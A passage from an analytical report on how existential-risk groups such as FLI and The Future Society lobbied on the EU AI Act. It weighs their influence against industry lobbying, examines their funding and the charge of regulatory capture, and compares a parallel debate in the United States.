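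FLI also played a part in that change of mood. Its letter calling for a pause appeared in March, and in April a group of MEPs, including Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, responded with an open letter. They rejected the FLI letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. Their response shows that FLI's letter reached the MEPs drafting the rules, but they had started drafting before it appeared and might have written equally strong rules without it.

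Groups with different worries wanted much the same rules. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter that FLI published in October 2022. In it, ten civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, asked for duties that developers would have to meet before their systems reached the market. If the letter influenced anyone, the groups behind it share the credit, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

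The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a separate brief in spring 2023 with researchers from the Mozilla Foundation and the Distributed AI Research Institute. They asked for a broad definition and duties at the development stage, and opposed letting developers use a legal disclaimer to avoid responsibility. These positions overlap closely with FLI's. But Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism, helped lead the brief, and its argument was based on harms that models had already caused. They also warned against narrow tests that could become a box-ticking exercise, whereas FLI wanted auditors to test models against a range of benchmarks.

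Lawmakers also had their own motives. A politician could support regulation to show that Europe can regulate Silicon Valley, without fearing extinction. Wang reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them.

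### The campaign against the rules

The groups also faced a much larger lobbying campaign by industry. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The watchdog later put industry's share of the Commission's 2023 meetings at 78 per cent, lower than the 87 per cent implied by these figures.

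These figures measure access, which does not guarantee success. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, concluded that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking. scilog's *The single market of interests* describes the research project behind such findings, which compared the wishes of more than 1,000 groups with the results of 70 Commission proposals. This comparison measures preference attainment, so it cannot show that lobbying caused the results, but it does mean that a small non-profit getting more of what it wanted than Google did would not be remarkable.

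The meeting counts are hard to interpret. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the most of any month that year, but Corporate Europe Observatory and Wang disagree about whether the lobbying worked, even though they are describing the same text. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks it did, because the Parliament gave up the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Wang thinks it failed, because the Parliament then imposed strict new duties on foundation models.

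During the trilogues, companies sent governments detailed amendments, including a 134-page document from Meta. Microsoft wanted to remove the requirement for independent experts to help check models, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act does not require developers to use outside experts. Microsoft, Google and Meta also opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a public summary of training content. Google asked negotiators to reject a separate tier for the most capable models, but the Act includes one.

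European start-ups probably did more damage to the Parliament's plan. Mistral, founded in April 2023, had only 22 employees, yet its representatives dined with President Macron. The German company Aleph Alpha met members of the German government twelve times between June and November, including once with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In November the French, German and Italian governments adopted the start-ups' arguments against regulating models.

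Wang concludes that these smaller firms achieved what the American companies had not. Both groups made much the same argument, that regulation would make Europe less competitive, but Wang thinks the start-ups succeeded because they had privileged access to their own governments and seemed more trustworthy as Europeans. Wang admits that the available documents leave gaps in this account. The governments were also inviting the founders to dinner because they themselves wanted a European rival to OpenAI, so it is hard to separate the start-ups' effect from that wish.

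Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Corporate Europe Observatory treats the deal as a major victory for the companies. The deal was weaker than the Parliament's position, but it included binding rules for models, and the three governments had opposed any such rules.

### Whether the rules would have passed anyway

Without the existential-risk groups, the rules would have failed only if the Parliament had either not written duties for model developers in the spring of 2023 or dropped them in December.

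The Parliament would very likely have written some duties for general-purpose AI without the groups' lobbying. MEPs had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022, ChatGPT had made it the most prominent one in the Act, and the AI Now brief and the rights groups were calling for similar duties. The groups' early work might still have been indispensable if it had kept the subject on the agenda until ChatGPT arrived, but by December 2022 the Council had postponed its decision and the Parliament had set the question aside.

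The binding rules could more plausibly have been dropped in December, because three of the EU's largest governments were demanding it. ControlAI's claim depends on its campaign having prevented that. But the Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting in November over the three governments' position, and European small-business groups were also asking for binding rules. Governments that held out also risked losing the whole Act, because Spain's presidency ended on 31 December and European elections were due in June. The campaign may have strengthened some people's resolve, but these pressures would have existed without it.

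The groups could more plausibly have changed the content of the rules for the most capable models. Rights groups and small firms had reasons to want duties on developers, but much less reason to ask for Recital 110's reference to loss of human control. FLI and ControlAI had strong reason to want it. But loss of control was also widely discussed in 2023 by AI researchers, company executives and the governments that met at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, and the drafters could have taken the idea from any of them.

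## Money, personal ties and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a law comes to serve a particular interest instead of the public. Someone who says that FLI and TFS captured the AI Act might mean that rich donors steer the groups, that the rules they asked for protect the largest AI companies, or that people who share their views now work for the regulator. Any one of these could be true of a group without the others being true.

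### FLI's endowment

In May 2021, a few weeks after the Commission proposed the Act, Vitalik Buterin gave FLI a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which he had apparently received only days earlier. FLI had begun that year with $2.4 million. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon 2024), published by Politico in March 2024, reported that the gift was worth $665.8 million. FLI had already declared it in a 2023 filing to the EU Transparency Register, at a value of €603 million, but hardly anyone had noticed.

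Bordelon wrote that the money "virtually guarantees" the Future of Life Institute (FLI) outsized influence over AI regulation. But FLI spent little of it on its own work while the EU was negotiating the Act. According to its audited accounts, it spent $5.1 million on programmes in 2022 and $5.4 million in 2023, across all its causes worldwide. It also transferred $372.7 million to other charities in 2022. Most of this was probably for safekeeping, since FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, told Politico that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to non-profits that manage assets and to a donor-advised fund (a charity account from which the donor recommends grants).

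FLI spends much less on lobbying in Brussels than Buterin gave it. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes FLI's register entry for 2024, which puts annual spending on EU advocacy at €446,619, about 0.07% of Buterin's gift. That figure includes salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did the work, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff.

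### Who pays for TFS

TFS has no such endowment and depends on a few donors. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which copies the EU register, lists a total 2023 budget of €1,990,992 and five major contributors.

| Donor | Contribution in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| FLI | €365,000 | 18% |
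| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

It is unclear who owns DALHAP, the largest donor. Fairphone (2023), a Dutch phone maker, lists it as a shareholder alongside funds that invest for social benefit, but does not name anyone behind it. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs donor-advised funds, so its €377,000 may have come from a client whom the register does not name. Readers of the register therefore cannot tell who provided more than half of TFS's budget.

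The other two outside donors are easier to trace. The Laidir Foundation belongs to Brian Lonergan, a Seattle energy trader, and Shauna Lonergan. Inside Philanthropy's *Brian and Shauna Lonergan* reports that they are interested in effective altruism and lists the Centre for Effective Altruism among the foundation's grantees. According to ImpactAlpha's *The Laidir Foundation*, the foundation's aims now include reducing risks from advanced AI, as well as reducing extreme poverty and reforming housing rules. The McGovern Foundation continues the philanthropy of the late founder of the technology publisher IDG and has no obvious tie to effective altruism.

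LobbyFacts lists seven meetings between TFS and senior Commission staff, but two are the same call about strategic foresight, entered twice. The other five concerned the AI Act, and three of those took place before the December 2023 deal. TFS spoke to a commissioner's adviser on 6 October, nine days after publishing its blueprint for tiers and eleven days before the press reported that negotiators were considering them. It had further calls on 23 and 30 November, while France, Germany and Italy were trying to take models out of the Act. The entries show that TFS had access at important points in the negotiations, but they give only a subject line, such as "AI Act", so they do not show what TFS asked for or whether it persuaded anyone.

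### How the sums compare

Technology companies spend far more than FLI on EU lobbying. Soler's *Big tech, banking, energy* (2025) reports declared annual budgets of €9 million for Meta and €7 million for Microsoft, about twenty and sixteen times what FLI spent in 2024. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that by 2026 the sector's 23 biggest spenders declared a combined €73 million a year, up from about €46 million in 2020. These budgets cover every EU law the companies care about, from privacy to competition, but if Meta spent only a tenth of its budget on AI, that would still be about twice FLI's entire EU spending.

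Digital-rights groups are a more awkward comparison for FLI, because they compete with it for the small share of attention that lawmakers give to civil society. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundation money for such groups, counted 14 contributing foundations and 30 supported organisations in its 2023 review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, and called the field "small and financially precarious". Many grantees expected to cut back or stop their AI work without another grant. The pool has since grown, but the €10 million that the fund announced in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* is about one-sixtieth of what Buterin gave FLI.

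The rights groups also depend on wealthy donors. The review found a "heavy reliance" on three foundations: Bosch; Open Society, founded by George Soros; and Luminate, set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife. If billionaire funding alone discredits a group, it discredits many of FLI's critics too. These critics do have a wider spread of donors than FLI, since the grantees named 41 foundations that supported them.

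### What the registers leave out

FLI did not have to publish its EU lobbying budget, because organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have been exempt since September 2021. Until January 2025, only about 400 top Commission officials had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. Soler reports that the Commission then extended the duty to around 1,500 officials and began publishing minutes, too late to cover the AI Act negotiations. National governments mostly fall outside the EU register, so it would not show FLI's contacts with French officials in early 2022, the period for which the case for its influence is strongest. LobbyControl also complains that the register has too few staff to check what lobbyists declare.

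An entry in Germany's lobby register, *Future of Life Institute* (Lobbyregister, 2026), shows that almost all of the roughly €38.5 million FLI received in donations in 2025 came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database of grant-makers, shows that FLI gave $162.6 million to establish Lightcone, and Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* names FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as its leader. Lightcone was therefore probably returning FLI's own endowment. The German entry is correct but could mislead readers into thinking that FLI had found a rich new patron, and it does not name Buterin, the likely origin of most of the money.

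### Whether donors steer the groups

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) assurance that Buterin has no role in its decisions is believable. He gave the money outright, so he has little leverage compared with a donor who can threaten not to renew an annual grant. In March 2026 Buterin publicly broke with FLI, and its treasurer, Anthony Aguirre, replied to his criticism. A donor who controlled FLI would hardly have needed to criticise it in public, although this happened two years after the Act passed. Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, had even less leverage over FLI. Its publication *Future of Life Institute* lists general-support grants totalling $626,000 between 2017 and 2020, less than a thousandth of Buterin's gift.

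Jaan Tallinn is both a donor to FLI and a member of its board. FLI previously stated on its finances page that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It now states that he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest. He also decides where other money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) ran a grant round that autumn for two funders, Tallinn and FLI.

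FLI has more leverage over TFS than Buterin has over FLI. It provided 18 per cent of TFS's budget in 2023. In April 2024 it gave another $120,000 for general support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future Society* (2024). Yet in 2023 TFS campaigned to divide general-purpose AI into tiers, which FLI had opposed that July, so FLI does not appear to have controlled TFS's position on one of the most important points of the Act.

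Donors can shape a field by choosing which groups grow, even if they give no orders. TFS had revenue of only $755,388 in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. Its work in 2021 and 2022 included advising the governments of Ghana and Tunisia on AI policy. In its register entry, TFS says that "as of 2023" it is concentrating on advanced AI systems. By then its budget had more than doubled, and nearly a third of it came from FLI and Laidir. ChatGPT would explain the change of focus equally well, since almost everyone in AI policy turned to advanced models that year. But a think tank that focused on, for example, AI in courtrooms would probably have found it harder to raise that money.

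### Whether the rules favour large AI companies

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that AI threatens human survival, told Politico that the rules FLI favours could entrench the leading companies. She was referring to government licences for AI development and limits on open-source models. A large company can afford the lawyers and testers needed to obtain a licence, but a start-up may not be able to. Tallinn's investments in Anthropic and Google DeepMind add to the suspicion, and in November 2023 he said that he would now concentrate on regulation, "perhaps hiring lobbyists".

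Cumming denied that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was pushing for rules that would benefit companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and called its efforts modest compared with the industry's campaign against regulation. FLI accepts no money from AI companies, but while the Act was still a proposal, it stated on its *About us* page that it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions".

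The companies did not behave as if the rules would help them. Weatherbed's *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations*, which draws on Commission documents obtained by Time magazine, reports that three OpenAI representatives met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system", though customers might put it to high-risk uses. FLI was then asking for the opposite. OpenAI later said it supported a separate category for foundation models, so it did not oppose every rule. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate".

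A company's lobbying against a rule does not prove that the rule hurts it, since the company may misjudge its interests or hope for something better. The text of the Act is better evidence. It requires no licence, places its heaviest duties on a handful of companies, and exempts most open models from the documentation duties. Small technology firms also wanted duties on model developers. Mitchell's argument fits some of what FLI asked for and did not get, especially outside certification before release. It also has some force for a start-up that wants to release a very capable model openly, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

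Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is a real conflict of interest, but it is hard to say whether it gives him a reason to favor or oppose stricter rules. Anthropic has to obey the heavier duties, but if it already does most of the required testing, the Act may cost it less than it costs a rival that does not. Readers of FLI's proposals ought to know that one of its board members could profit from such a difference, whatever his motives.

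### People inside the AI Office

More recently, the charge of capture has concerned the people who enforce the Act rather than the Act itself. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that an agenda focused on catastrophe "holds increasing sway" there. People in the rival tradition of AI ethics would put human rights first.

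A more specific example is the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it that a model may pose a systemic risk. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. Moës led work on European AI policy during the negotiations at TFS, which helped argue for the rules, and later became its executive director. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI companies, but not of groups that lobbied for it.

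These appointments cannot explain the text of the Act, because the AI Office opened only after the December 2023 deal, but they could affect which risks the office pursues first. One innocent explanation is that few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who do learned it because they feared catastrophe. A regulator that excluded them would have to hire from the companies it regulates or go without that expertise. Even if they were hired for their expertise, these officials still bring their priorities to the job.

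People with other priorities also hold positions under the Act. In November 2026 its Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a Portuguese AI company and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The latter, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, belongs to an organisation that had criticised the draft Code of Practice for neglecting discrimination. The Commission has also scrutinised Anthropic, the AI company with the best-known ties to effective altruism. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked both Anthropic and OpenAI for more information about recent safety incidents.

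Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies that make AI models had privileged access to the drafting of the Code. They had dedicated workshops with the experts chairing the drafting groups, while most other participants had to submit written questions in advance and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the existential-risk groups, said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act had not made it mandatory to include civil society at all. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and it became one in the next draft. The drafters may have agreed with the companies for reasons of their own. Because the Code gives priority to catastrophic risks, its drafting is the obvious place to look for capture by like-minded officials, but the companies' request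 and the change that followed are better documented than any influence from effective altruists in the AI Office.

The watchdog also found commercial ties among the consultants who helped the office run the process. One was CEPS, the think tank that had criticised longtermists after the 2023 deal. Its paying corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

### The American version of the argument

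Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made a similar case about Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

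Here an outside funder was paying people inside the legislature, a more direct involvement in lawmaking than anything on record about FLI or TFS in Brussels. The financial ties to AI companies were also closer. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk or pursue particular policies, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

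Richer opponents soon organised against the network. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

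By September 2026 the attacks were coming from the US government. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The critics in 2023 had feared that effective altruists would protect the leading AI companies from tougher rules, whereas the Trump administration complained that they wanted too many rules. Its campaign does not seem to have reassured the public, since a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
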